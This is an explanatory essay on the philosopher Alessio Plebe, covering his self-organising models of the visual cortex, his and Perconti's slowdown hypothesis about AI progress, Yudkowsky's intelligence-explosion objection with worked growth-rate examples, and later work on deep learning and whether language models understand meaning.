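# Alessio Plebe and the slowdown hypothesis about artificial intelligence

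## From engineering to models of the visual cortex (1981 to 2011)

Alessio Plebe is an Italian philosopher of science at the University of Messina who started out as an electronic engineer. He defends the slowdown hypothesis about the future of artificial intelligence, which he published in 2012 with Pietro Perconti, a philosopher at the same university. They argue that breakthroughs in simulating the mind tend to be followed by slower progress, because each breakthrough reveals how complex the rest of the mind is. Most of Plebe's other work is about neural networks, programs made of simple connected units that learn by changing the strengths of their connections, and what people can learn from them about the brain.

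The slowdown hypothesis answers an older argument for the opposite forecast. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good observed, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would therefore beat them at designing machines too. The philosopher David Chalmers laid the reasoning out premise by premise in *The Singularity* (2010). In outline it has four steps:

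1. People build an AI about as capable as a human being.
2. Human-level AI then designs an AI more capable than itself.
3. The more capable AI is also a better designer, so it designs a better one still, and the process repeats.
4. After enough repetitions, capability has run far past the human level.

Good called this an "intelligence explosion". According to the singularity hypothesis, human-level AI would soon lead to far more capable AI through such an explosion.

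The argument depends mostly on the repetition. A better designer gets more done in a year, but the next improvement may also be harder to find, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the waiting times (2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on) add up to less than four years, however many redesigns there are. If each redesign instead takes 50 percent longer than the one before, the fifth takes about ten years and the tenth about 77. Chalmers counted such diminishing returns, in which each further gain in capability takes more effort than the last, among the possible obstacles to his argument.

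Plebe worked as an engineer for about twenty years before he took up philosophy. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2021), he earned an engineering degree in Rome in 1981 and then worked in Catania, Sicily, first on image processing for an agricultural company and from 1990 in the robotics and AI department of a farming research consortium. He used neural networks there as practical tools, and co-wrote papers on a network that controls the arm of an orange-picking robot (1996) and on a video system that grades oranges in real time (1998). The European research programme ESPRIT chose the fruit-grading project as one of its success stories. He moved to Messina in 2002 and finished a doctorate in the philosophy of language at Palermo in 2003. His post at Messina was in computer science until 2015, when he switched to philosophy of science, and he became full professor in 2021.

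### How the cortical models work

Signals from the eye travel through the thalamus to V1, the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head. Most cells in V1 respond strongly to an edge or bar at one particular angle and weakly to other angles, although the thalamic cells that feed them respond about equally to all angles. Neighbouring cells respond best to similar angles, so the preferred angle changes gradually across the surface. V1 is the most studied part of the brain, and Plebe and Perconti later used the history of that study as evidence of a slowdown. Signals then pass from V1 to V2, where some cells respond to corners.

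This arrangement seems to depend on some kind of learning. It appears before an animal has seen anything, which might suggest that the genes specify it, but it does not develop properly without the spontaneous activity that runs through the visual system in the dark. In 1973 Christoph von der Malsburg showed mathematically that two local rules can produce the arrangement. One is Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the units at both its ends are active together. The other is competition, in which the total strength of the connections that reach a unit stays fixed, so one connection can gain only at the expense of others.

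Plebe worked with LISSOM (Laterally Interconnected Synergetically Self-Organizing Map), a descendant of that model from Risto Miikkulainen's group at the University of Texas. In *Computational Maps in the Visual Cortex* (2005), Miikkulainen, Bednar, Choe and colleagues varied the orientation of the input, the eye it came from and its direction of movement, and LISSOM developed maps much like those in real cortex.

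A LISSOM network is a stack of flat sheets of units. Each unit receives input from a circular patch of the sheet below it, and also from neighbours on its own sheet, some of which excite it while others inhibit it. Plebe (2006), in *Learning Visual Invariance*, writes the activity of unit $i$ at time step $k$ as

$$x_i^{(k)} = f\left(\gamma_A\,\vec{a}_i\cdot\vec{v}_i + \gamma_E\,\vec{e}_i\cdot\vec{x}^{(k-1)} - \gamma_H\,\vec{h}_i\cdot\vec{x}^{(k-1)}\right)$$

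Here $\vec{v}_i$ is the activity in the patch below, and $\vec{x}^{(k-1)}$ is the activity of the neighbours one step earlier. The vectors $\vec{a}_i$, $\vec{e}_i$ and $\vec{h}_i$ hold the strengths of the connections from below, of the exciting neighbours and of the inhibiting ones. Three constants, the $\gamma$s, fix how much each source counts, and the function $f$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The program repeats the calculation, typically about ten times, until the sheet settles. Then the connections change:

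$$\Delta\vec{a}_i = \frac{\vec{a}_i + \eta\,x_i\,\vec{v}_i}{\lVert\vec{a}_i + \eta\,x_i\,\vec{v}_i\rVert} - \vec{a}_i$$

The product $x_i\vec{v}_i$ is the Hebbian part. It is large only where the unit and its input are active together, and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Dividing by the length of the vector creates competition between the connections. For example, suppose a unit has two input connections, each of strength 0.71, and the unit and its first input are fully active while the second input is silent. With $\eta$ at 0.5, the first connection rises to 0.86, and the second falls to 0.51 solely because of the division.

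The connections within a sheet follow the same kind of rule, and they organize the sheet. In Plebe's V1 sheet, excitation reaches 1.5 units and inhibition reaches 7, so close neighbours come to respond to the same thing and units farther apart to different things. The network learns without being given the right answers, whereas most deep learning corrects a network by comparing its output with a target.

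### Recognising an object from any side

A mug looks different from different sides, so a vision system has to treat very different flat images as views of one object. Vision researchers call this ability invariance, and most models of the time achieved it with a mathematical strategy that the designer had built in. Plebe wanted to see whether invariance would emerge without one. The model in Plebe and Domenella (2007), *Object recognition by artificial cortical maps*, assumes that recognition works from the flat view on the retina, without geometrical reconstruction of the object, and that the genes do not hardwire any of the processing recognition needs.

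Plebe had tested invariance in a similar network the year before. The input was COIL-100, a public collection of photographs of 100 ordinary objects on a turntable, with 72 views of each taken 5 degrees apart. Fixed filters modelled the retina and thalamus. One stream of sheets then processed brightness and another processed colour, and both fed into a top sheet that Plebe named after the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a brain region that people use to recognise objects.

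Plebe first compared how much the pictures changed under rotation with how much the LOC sheet's response changed. After a turn of 10 degrees, the average correlation was 0.904 between the two pictures and 0.990 between the two responses. After 60 degrees, the figures were 0.648 and 0.848. The response changed less than the image, but a sheet that responded identically to everything would score a perfect 1, so he also tested whether the sheet distinguished different objects. He fed its activity to a classifier that groups similar patterns without supervision, labelled each group with the object that appeared in it most often, and counted how many of the 72 views of each object were in a group with the right label.

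| Views of each object in training | Mean accuracy over all 72 views | Share of objects with every view correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.816 | 37% |
| 9 | 0.817 | 38% |
| 18 | 0.832 | 41% |
| 36 | 0.801 | 42% |
| 72 | 0.820 | 32% |

Guessing would score 0.01. Plebe concluded that a small fraction of the views is enough to learn almost all the invariance the LOC sheet can reach, and the table supports this. Using 24 times as many views brought no real improvement, so the network's design was presumably why it failed on the remaining fifth of the pictures. The score is also a little generous, because Plebe's definitions seem to use the same pictures to assign the labels and to measure accuracy. It therefore measures how cleanly the sheet groups views more than how well it handles new ones.

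Plebe described a larger model, with hearing and words added, in *Self-Organization of Object Categories in a Cortical Artificial Model*. Its training roughly followed the stages of a child's development. First, the V1 sheet received elongated blobs at random angles, which stood in for the waves of activity that cross the retina before birth. Then the V2 sheet began to learn as well, and the blobs came in pairs that met at one end, like corners. The network next received photographs from COIL-100, with eight views per object in most runs. In the last stage, it received each photograph together with a spoken name from one of 38 categories, such as cup, frog or telephone. A speech synthesiser pronounced the names in a male and a female voice.

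The model's V1 developed an orientation map like those in biological brains, with angles that change gradually except at a few abrupt breaks. Units in V2 came to respond to angles, especially in the range of 60 and 150 degrees, and neuroscientists had recently found angle-selective cells in the real V2. The LOC sheet identified individual objects with an average score of 0.638, where chance is again 0.01.

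Plebe tried two designs for the top of the network, where sight and sound meet. One was another LISSOM sheet, which he likened to the prefrontal cortex. The other was a self-organising map, an older and simpler design that picks a single winning unit for each input. Plebe considers it a significant departure from real cortical circuits. He could compare the two at only one point, when both voices were used. There the LISSOM sheet, the design closer to the brain, categorised objects with an average accuracy of 0.690, while the simpler map reached 0.950. He scored them in different ways, which may explain part of the gap.

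### From the models to philosophy

Plebe came to see the cortex as one learning mechanism repeated everywhere, with the differences between areas coming from experience. In the old dispute about whether people are born with concepts, this commits him to the view that they learn them.

Nativists hold that a good part of the human conceptual system is innate. The obvious evidence against them is plasticity, the brain's capacity to reorganise itself, but Laurence and Margolis (2015) argue in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity* that plasticity does not undermine nativism. On this view, even the most dramatic reorganisations stay within innate limits, because areas of the cortex differ from birth in what they compute, how they learn or which inputs they let through. Plebe and the philosopher Marco Mazzone replied in *Neural plasticity and concepts ontogeny* (2016). They grant that genes may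 constrain which parts of the brain connect to which, but find little support for any further innate difference between or within cortical areas. The cortex, they argue, repeats substantially identical computational units indefinitely, and any portion of it shows Hebbian learning that depends on its input.

Researchers have measured how similar those units are, and they disagree. Plebe (2018), in *The search of "canonical" explanations for the cerebral cortex*, reviews the neuron counts. One famous study found about 110 neurons through the depth of a patch of cortex 30 micrometres wide in nearly every area of every mammal it covered, except V1, which had about 270. Other researchers have reported twofold or threefold variation in density. Plebe judges the cortex uniform enough that it is puzzling how such similar tissue can support vision, language and planning.

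Since the 1970s many neuroscientists have looked for the answer in a "canonical" circuit, a basic wiring pattern that every area shares. To explain the variety, Gordon Shepherd suggested that each region adds its own subcircuits, while Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin suggested that the same circuit receives different inputs and sends its output to different places. Plebe thinks an experiment on ferrets counts against both. Researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the thalamus that serves hearing. The auditory cortex then grew clusters of orientation-tuned cells resembling those of V1, and the animals could see with it. The input did make the difference, as Douglas and Martin could fairly reply, but it did so by reorganising the circuit as the animal grew, and a diagram of the adult circuit doesn't show that process. Plebe adds a thought experiment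 in which every connection in an orientation-selective column of V1 is given the average strength. The wiring diagram stays the same, but the column loses its selectivity.

His complaint is that the search for a canonical circuit has neglected development, which models of the LISSOM type simulate. It is harder to say whether they simulate it correctly, because a network can end up looking like the cortex without having developed in the same way. For example, the model's V2 units respond to angles, but Boynton (2004) accounted for recordings from real V2 cells by adding together the responses of two V1 cells, without any account of learning. A cell that had learned its connections by Hebb's rule would respond to a corner in the same way as a cell whose genes had wired it to the same two V1 cells, so the recordings can't be used to distinguish them. Plebe also helped his network learn to respond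 to angles by feeding it corners at the stage when V2 began to learn.

Plebe discusses this problem in the 2018 paper, where he faults an early theory of the cortex by David Marr for risking what the philosopher William Bechtel called "vacuous functional analysis", which means working out steps that might produce a system's behaviour but that the system does not actually go through. He also borrows a test from David Kaplan and Carl Craver, who hold that a model explains a phenomenon only to the extent that its variables correspond to identifiable parts of the real mechanism and its equations to causal relations among them. Plebe finds that the canonical circuits do not strictly pass, because each of their units stands for an unspecified population of cells. His own sheets are open to the same objection, since his V1 has a little over nine thousand units (96 on a side) for an area that contains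 more than a hundred million neurons in humans. He also sent shape and colour through separate sheets as a simplification, while acknowledging evidence that almost all visual areas process both.

The models are more useful as evidence of what is possible. If Hebbian learning and competition are enough to make a network tolerate changes of viewpoint, a brain could do the same without an inborn theory of three-dimensional shape, though real brains may work differently. The rewired ferrets are better evidence than any of the simulations for the stronger claim that the cortex shapes itself to its input.

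## The slowdown hypothesis and Yudkowsky's objection (2011 to 2013)

Plebe and Perconti put a short version of their forecast online in 2011 as *The slowdown hypothesis*. The full chapter appeared a year later in *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. It was followed by a short reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely.

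Plebe and Perconti agree with their opponents that people may well build human-like machines. They are not convinced by any of the philosophical objections to "strong AI", the idea that a machine could really have a mind. They doubt only that machines would then advance rapidly. They say there is "no knockdown argument" that a slowdown is built into the development of AI, only good evidence that it has happened so far. The hypothesis therefore depends heavily on its historical cases, and they give three.

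### Three breakthroughs and what came after

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described angle-selective cells in V1, and by 1980 David Marr and Ellen Hildreth had a mathematical model of edge detection. Many people expected artificial vision as good as human vision to follow. In 2011 Plebe and Perconti wrote that there had been no similar discovery since, and that almost nothing beyond V1 was known or had been rigorously simulated. In the chapter they say only that V1 does a small and simple part of vision, and that it turned out to do more than detect edges.

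Plebe and Perconti had reason to soften the wording, because a diagram in their chapter shows the pace increasing if each simulation counts as a start on a new problem. The diagram covers thirteen simulated parts of the visual system. Two of the simulations date from the 1970s, none from the 1980s, five from the 1990s and six from 2001 to 2007. Two are Plebe's own. Plebe and Perconti offer the diagram as evidence that vision keeps branching into new problems, but they admit that their choice of branches is largely subjective.

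The language example is Jeffrey Elman's recurrent network of 1990. It processed a sentence one word at a time and tried to predict the next word, using its own previous state as a kind of memory. It learned word categories and some grammar this way, though with a tiny vocabulary. Plebe and Perconti say that no model of the next twenty years achieved anything comparable, and that later systems made only small improvements while adding much more complexity. They name one such system, from 1993, but give no measure for comparing it with Elman's. A reader who commented on the 2011 post doubted that Elman's network was a breakthrough. To this reader, who admitted to having only glanced at the paper, the network looked like a way of learning which words tend to follow which, rather than syntax.

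The oldest case is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, which describe how ions crossing a nerve cell's membrane produce an electrical impulse. Plebe and Perconti call it the biggest success in the mathematical modelling of brain functions, and find it odd that nothing of similar importance has followed. In 2011 they said that the transmission of signals between cells and the growth of nerve fibres had no mathematical model, but in 2012 they cited models of both and complained that such models were missing or oversimplified.

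Only the vision case shows a breakthrough revealing how complicated everything else is. The language case is a small model that nobody had managed to scale up, and the nerve impulse is a great success with no equal after it. If you pick the biggest success in a field's history, whatever came later is smaller by definition. The same worry applies to some extent to all three cases, since a field that moves at a constant average pace will still look slow in the decades after its most famous result. A fair test would also include fields that kept advancing, such as machine calculation, which the chapter itself mentions. Calculating machines overtook people at arithmetic long ago, and progress there accumulated without stalling.

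### A gap that widens while machines improve

The chapter also puts the slowdown into a formula. Plebe and Perconti don't present it as a law of scientific discovery, only as a way to see how a field could slow down. They treat intelligence as a set $P$ of elementary processes. Each process has a performance $b_p$ between 0 (completely dull) and 1 (fully intelligent), and the distance still to go is

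$$D=\sum_{p\in P}(1-b_p)$$

Research steadily improves every process. But after $T$ years of work, a fraction $\varphi$ of the processes "spawn" a new one, because researchers find that a process is really two, or stumble on another that intelligence also needs. The number of processes then grows as $(2\varphi)^{t/T}$. In one of the authors' examples $T$ is five years and $\varphi$ is 0.6, so one process becomes about 38 in a century, and $D$ rises from 1 to about 18. (The multiplier should arguably be $1+\varphi$, since the processes that spawn nothing don't go away. That would make the gap wider still.)

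$D$ rises even as the machines improve, because the maximum total performance rises too. After a century in this example, the maximum is about 38, and the machines have gone from zero to about 20. Their total performance grows exponentially, as does the gap. The formula assumes there are enough researchers to work on all 38 processes at the old pace, which may be too generous, but it doesn't describe machines whose abilities level off.

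Plebe and Perconti also give a more optimistic version, in which spawning becomes rarer and later discoveries matter less. The $i$-th process gets a weight of $i^{-b}$, and $D$ then stays around 1 for the whole century. This result depends on $b$, which they set to 0.9 in one run and 0.8 in the other. If $b$ is above 1, $D$ eventually shrinks to zero, even though new processes keep appearing forever. They don't estimate $b$, $T$ or $\varphi$ from data, so the formula doesn't show which case we are in.

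The gap widens partly because people have changed what they mean by intelligence. The authors argue that early AI researchers simplified intelligence by treating it as computation in a mind without a body, much as Galileo ignored friction when he studied balls rolling down a slope. Results accumulated as long as that definition stayed the same. Since then, researchers have added emotional, musical, spatial and social intelligence, moral reasoning and the understanding of metaphor. A machine can fall further behind this growing list without getting worse at designing machines, the one ability Good's argument needs.

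Plebe and Perconti anticipate this reply and answer that nobody had ever built a system able to design a new algorithm, and that so-called automatic programming only helped human programmers write code. This answer is now out of date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists several ways AI has contributed to AI research, including a more efficient method of multiplying matrices, which an AI system designed in 2022. Even in 2012, Plebe and Perconti's answer was only about whether the feedback loop had started, not what would happen once it did.

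### The argument from social intelligence and consciousness

Social intelligence gets the most attention of the additions to the list. Plebe and Perconti say that, under the singularity hypothesis, a mind is one individual's set of skills, which someone could gradually improve until they exceed ours. Much of cognitive science has moved away from that view. In the newer views, what a thought is about depends partly on the world outside the head, and thinking depends on how the body acts and on understanding other people.

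The 2011 version then discusses consciousness. People predict what others will do by simulating them, imagining themselves in the other person's place. The simulation needs an inner space to run in, and the authors identify this with the space in which people silently talk to themselves, which is part of consciousness. So human-like intelligence needs social understanding, which in turn needs consciousness. But researchers studying consciousness keep finding new and harder problems, such as why experience has a subjective quality at all, and the authors take this as another case of the slowdown.

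The reader who had doubts about Elman also replied that consciousness adds no work, because if intelligence requires consciousness, anyone who builds intelligence has also built consciousness, and if it doesn't, builders can leave consciousness out. The reader is right that consciousness can't be extra work if it is already part of intelligence. But finding out that intelligence has a very hard component could still be a reason to think that intelligence is harder than it looked. That depends on whether the builder has to understand the component first, and evolution produced conscious animals without understanding anything. The link between prediction and simulation is also weak. A machine might predict people from regularities in their behaviour, with no inner space, and the authors give no reason why it couldn't.

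In the chapter they cut most of this and say only that intelligence in its human form requires some kind of consciousness. The broader point about social minds remains, but it may favour machines. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) points out that human scientists have to share ideas through speech and spend years in school learning what others already know, whereas a program can be copied.

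### Yudkowsky's objection

In his printed reply, Yudkowsky doesn't discuss the three cases. He takes the hypothesis to be a claim about diminishing returns to design effort and argues that this claim doesn't fit history.

Yudkowsky first argues that if returns had diminished, the last steps in the evolution of human intelligence should have been the slowest. But it took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and only a few million to get from there to us. In the 2013 paper he adds an argument about energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's supply. If better "algorithms" let a brain do the same work with fewer cells, and extra thinking were worth little, brains would have shrunk to save energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so the benefit of extra thinking must have outweighed the energy it used.

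In the printed reply, Yudkowsky assumes that evolutionary pressure on intelligence was constant. In the longer paper, he says it probably rose once hominids competed mainly with their brains. The accelerating growth of brains could then reflect only linear returns, where twice the selection gives twice the improvement. He still thinks returns can't have fallen much. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction $s$ has only about a $2s$ chance of spreading through the whole population, so evolution would have stalled if the improvements had become ever smaller. He also mentions a bias that is hard to correct for, because planets where the evolution of intelligence did stall have nobody to observe it.

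He next cites technology, where he again sees roughly constant inputs and growing outputs. This argument is weaker. Ord notes that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, has needed more and more labour and capital. The economist Charles Jones based a well-known 1995 model on the idea that new ideas get harder to find and that a growing population of researchers makes up for it. If that is right, technology has had diminishing returns, which people have overcome with greater effort.

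Yudkowsky then argues that an AI that designs AIs creates a feedback loop, because its output becomes its input, whereas natural selection and human engineers are outside the minds they improve. To prevent an explosion, he argues, all the historical curves would have to turn down sharply just after passing the human level, and he sees no reason why they should. He complains that sceptics either ignore the loop or invent formulas that history contradicts, and he puts Plebe and Perconti in the second group.

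Yudkowsky illustrates the loop with a nuclear pile, in which each neutron splits an atom and releases more neutrons. In the first pile, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, so the number doubled in about 1,156 generations. This took two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the doubling would have taken a tenth of a second. The example shows that a tiny surplus is enough for large growth if it repeats, and that the speed depends on how long each round takes, but it can't show that AI has a surplus. The pile's returns are strictly linear, so the factor stays the same from one generation to the next, while the slowdown hypothesis claims that it would fall for AI. Yudkowsky says in the 2013 paper that he intends no argument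 by analogy.

Most of this objection doesn't address what Plebe and Perconti wrote. Their formula measures a gap over time and doesn't plot effort against intelligence. Fossils also can't refute a claim about what neuroscientists discovered after 1959. But the objection does weaken the inference from the cases to the forecast. If new parts of a mind generally became harder to add as the mind grew more complex, evolution should have met the same difficulty, and the fossil record gives little sign that it did.

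### The growth rate each side needs

A small example, which is an illustration and not the authors' own model, makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that capability $I$ grows as

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=cI^{k}$$

The constant $c$ sets the overall speed, and $k$ says how much a more capable system speeds up further progress. Each doubling of $I$ then takes $2^{1-k}$ times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes one year, the results are:

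| $k$ | First four doublings, in years | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 2 years |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 years |
| 0.415 | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 | 113 years |
| 0 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1,023 years |
| −1 | 1, 4, 16, 64 | about 350,000 years |

With $k=2$, all the doublings happen within two years. Yudkowsky needs $k$ above 1 for doublings to keep getting faster. If $k$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but between 0 and 1 the amount gained per year still rises. In their chapter, Plebe and Perconti doubt that even linear growth could go on indefinitely, which requires $k$ below 0, so values from 0 to 1 fit neither position.

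Yudkowsky's own method puts him closer to the middle than his reply suggests. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, *sustained strong recursion*, he explained how to add self-improvement to a historical curve. If steady outside effort produces an output $y=F(t)$, then a system that improves itself follows $dy/dt=F(y)$. An output that grew as the square of time gives $k=2$. He concedes that sublinear returns make the self-improving version slower than the original. Linear returns, the cautious reading of the fossils in his 2013 paper, give $k=1$, which is exponential growth. This could still be very fast if $c$ is large, but the doubling time stays constant.

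The value of $k$ also depends on who does the research, which is a more serious problem for the slowdown hypothesis. In Jones's model with a fixed number of human researchers, $k$ is $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI systems do the research, every improvement in their efficiency also adds to the workforce, and Ord shows that $k$ becomes $1+\lambda-\beta$. Here $\lambda$ is at most 1, and is lower the more researchers get in each other's way. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.585 and $\lambda$ is 0.8. With human researchers, $k$ is 0.415 and each doubling takes about 50 percent longer than the last. With AI researchers, $k$ is 1.215 and each doubling takes about 14 percent less time than the last. Plebe and Perconti's cases, taken at face value, are evidence that $\beta$ is large. But they all come from a time when people did the research, so we can't tell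 from them whether $\beta$ is larger than $\lambda$.

Ord adds two warnings about equations of this kind. If each generation of AI systems takes at least some minimum time, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large $k$ is, though it can still grow faster than exponentially. The value of $k$ also depends on how capability is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Their $k$ is 0 when capability is measured in Elo points and 1 when it is measured by those odds.

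Nobody has settled the question since. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of an intelligence explosion haven't adequately supported their growth assumptions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats diminishing returns as a reason to expect slow progress, but says self-improvement could outweigh them. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), software alone produces an explosion only if the returns to research exceed 1, and the growth rate falls if they are below it.

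### Whether AI has to go through the brain

Two of the three cases come from neuroscience, so they bear on AI only if progress in AI depends on finding out how the brain works. Plebe and Perconti come close to saying that it does. They discuss two of IBM's successes: Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. They don't count either as a step towards general intelligence, partly because each does only one thing and partly because neither works like a brain. (They describe Deep Blue as a search through 700,000 grandmaster games, although its strength came mostly from calculating ahead.) They prefer IBM's project to build chips that imitate nerve cells, but expect it to go slowly because nobody knows what the brain's circuits compute.

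Watson could hardly hold an ordinary conversation, but leaving out the successes that owe nothing to neuroscience makes a slowdown much easier to find. Chess programs kept improving after Deep Blue, and by 2013 Yudkowsky could point to one that was far ahead of Kasparov while running at 2.8 billion operations per second. Plebe and Perconti call the imitation of nerve cells only "one of the main roads" to intelligent machines, and Elman had already made some progress with another approach. His network learned word categories by predicting text, without his having to find out first how the brain learns them.

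## Why deep learning works and whether networks understand (2019 to 2025)

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took Elman's approach much further. From about 2012, engineers used it to recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech and translate text better than earlier programs could, before neuroscientists had explained how people do these things. In *The Unbearable Shallow Understanding of Deep Learning* (2019), Plebe and Giorgio Grasso ask why deep learning works so well, and the "shallow understanding" in the title is mainly people's limited understanding of it.

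Plebe and Grasso first set aside the part of deep learning's success that comes from marketing and from fashion among researchers, and find that the rest still needs explaining. Many people credit faster computers, which Plebe and Grasso consider relevant but insufficient. Fast processors made it practical to train large networks on large datasets. But engineers were already building special chips for neural networks in 1992, and speed can't explain why a network trained on one set of photographs gives correct answers about new ones.

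They reach the same conclusion about neuroscience. The layered design draws partly on the cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in V1, through networks that Kunihiko Fukushima built in the 1970s and 1980s. The learning method draws much less on neuroscience. Most deep networks learn by backpropagation, in which a program starts from the error in the output and works backwards through the layers, adjusting each connection to reduce that error. Nobody has shown that the cortex does this. Plebe's cortical models learned in a more brain-like way, but engineers built the successful systems without them.

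Plebe and Grasso think mathematics is the most promising place to look for an explanation of why deep learning works, although the results they review are scattered and cover only a few kinds of network. They conclude that most of the explanation is still missing. This is awkward for the slowdown hypothesis. In 2012 Plebe and Perconti had expected brain-like chips to progress slowly because nobody knew what the brain's circuits compute. By Plebe's own account in 2019, nobody knew why deep networks worked either, and this had not slowed the engineers down.

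### What an extra layer adds

One of the mathematical results, from Bianchini and Scarselli's *On the Complexity of Neural Network Classifiers* (2014), concerns depth. They consider a network that answers yes or no to each input. The inputs that get a yes form a region, and the more complex its shape, the harder the task the network can perform. They measure this complexity by adding up the region's Betti numbers, which count its separate pieces, the holes through them and the equivalents of holes in higher dimensions. A disc scores 1, while a ring scores 2 because it has one piece and one hole. Two separate discs also score 2.

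They then work out how high the score can go. For a fixed number of inputs, it can grow only polynomially as a single hidden layer of a common type of unit gets wider, but it can grow exponentially in networks with many layers.

A small example with one input shows why. Suppose that each layer computes

$$t(x)=1-2x^2$$

This folds the interval from −1 to 1 in half, because $x$ and $-x$ give the same result, and stretches it back to its full length. The network accepts an input if the final value is at least 0. After one fold, the accepted inputs form a single piece, from −0.71 to 0.71. After two folds they form two pieces, from −0.92 to −0.38 and from 0.38 to 0.92. Every further fold doubles the number of pieces, so ten folds give 512. Two units with an arctangent response can approximate one fold as closely as necessary, so twenty units in ten layers are enough. A single layer of $h$ such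 units can produce at most $h$ pieces, so it needs at least 512 units to produce the same result.

The result is about what a network could compute with the right connections, not whether training will find them or whether the network will then be right about new inputs. In *A topological description of loss surfaces based on Betti Numbers*, Bucarelli, D'Inverno and colleagues have since applied the same measure to the loss surface, the landscape of errors that a network descends as it learns. They found that skip connections, which let signals jump over layers, leave its topology unchanged in certain cases. Skip connections make very deep networks easier to train, so in those cases the benefit must come from something that a count of pieces and holes doesn't measure.

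In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported that a network's errors on new inputs often start to fall again once it is large enough to memorise its training data. Textbook statistics had led people to expect the opposite. Their finding described the success of large networks more than it explained it.

### Engineers' networks as models of the mind

Perconti and Plebe argue in *Deep learning and cognitive science* (2020) that deep neural networks can inform the study of the mind even though engineers built them for other purposes. They compare this to exaptation in biology, in which a structure that evolved for one use comes to serve another.

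Their main example is vision. Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte (2014) compared many computer models with the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area. For every pair of pictures, they calculated how differently a model responded to the two, and did the same for the brain. They could then compare the two sets of differences without matching individual units to neurons. A deep network trained on labelled photographs came closest to the brain. Perconti and Plebe find this puzzling, because such a network has no body, does not act, ignores context and receives only still images. In 2012 they had argued against the singularity hypothesis by pointing to the importance of the body and of other people, both of which this network lacked.

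Language offers a similar case. Researchers at Google developed the transformer, the design behind current language models, in 2017 to improve machine translation. It turns each word into a list of numbers and lets every word in a text influence how the network processes the others. In *Getting Even with Cognitive Science*, a chapter of Ternullo and Antonelli's *Artificial Minds, Realism and Evidence in Science* (2025), Plebe and his doctoral student Alessandro Acciai point out that activity inside transformers resembles activity in the brain's language areas.

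The obvious objection is that similar activity doesn't require a similar mechanism. Any two systems that tell faces from chairs will respond differently to faces and chairs, however they do it. Most parts of a deep network don't correspond to parts of the brain, so by Kaplan and Craver's test it doesn't explain vision. The networks can still help rule out theories. If a network without a body can match the visual cortex this well, that is evidence against any theory on which that pattern of activity depends on having a body.

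### Coding, curing and self-driving cars

In a paper that PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists among his works, Plebe also describes how deep learning shifts programming from "coding" to "curing", with self-driving cars as the case study. Coders write the instructions that a program follows. In curing, engineers choose and correct the data that a network learns from. To make a car stop for cyclists at night, for example, a coder would change a rule, while someone curing the data would add night-time footage of cyclists and retrain the network. Nobody has written down the rule that the retrained network follows, so nobody can check it line by line. This is a practical example of the ignorance that Plebe and Grasso described.

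Plebe also co-wrote *Moral dilemmas in self-driving cars* (2020) with Chiara Lucifora, Grasso and Perconti. It discusses accidents in which the car can't avoid harming someone, and who is liable afterwards. The "A. Plebe" who wrote several engineering papers on self-driving with Mauro Da Lio appears to be a different researcher, Alice Plebe. Alessio Plebe's 2021 CV lists no paper with Da Lio.

### Do language models understand?

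Plebe and Perconti defend language models against critics who deny that the models understand anything. In *Do Machines Really Understand Meaning? (Again)* (Perconti and Plebe, 2023), they say these critics are repeating arguments from decades ago. They think the social impact of the new machines, rather than any scientific discovery, revived these arguments, and that the arguments fail when applied to the way deep networks handle meaning.

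The best-known old argument is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. His answers are perfect but he understands none of them, and Searle concludes that a computer running a program doesn't understand either. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made another argument in 1988. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and they argued that nothing in a neural network guarantees this. The recent complaint that networks generalise only to items that resemble their training data goes back to this second argument, according to *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023).

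But an old argument can still be a good one, whatever the critics' motives. Better networks count partly against Fodor and Pylyshyn, because a network that reliably handles both sentences has the ability they thought it might lack. They don't count against Searle, who grants from the start that the answers are perfect. Anyone who wants to answer Searle has to find a fault in his reasoning, for instance by arguing that the man is only one part of a system that does understand.

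In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, the philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus (2024) offers a newer argument that leaves open whether other machines could understand. She proposes that a system understands only if the meanings of its internal states help explain what it does, and that it isn't enough for those states to carry information about meaning. Words with related meanings tend to appear in similar places, so a network that tracks only where words appear will look as if it tracks what they mean.

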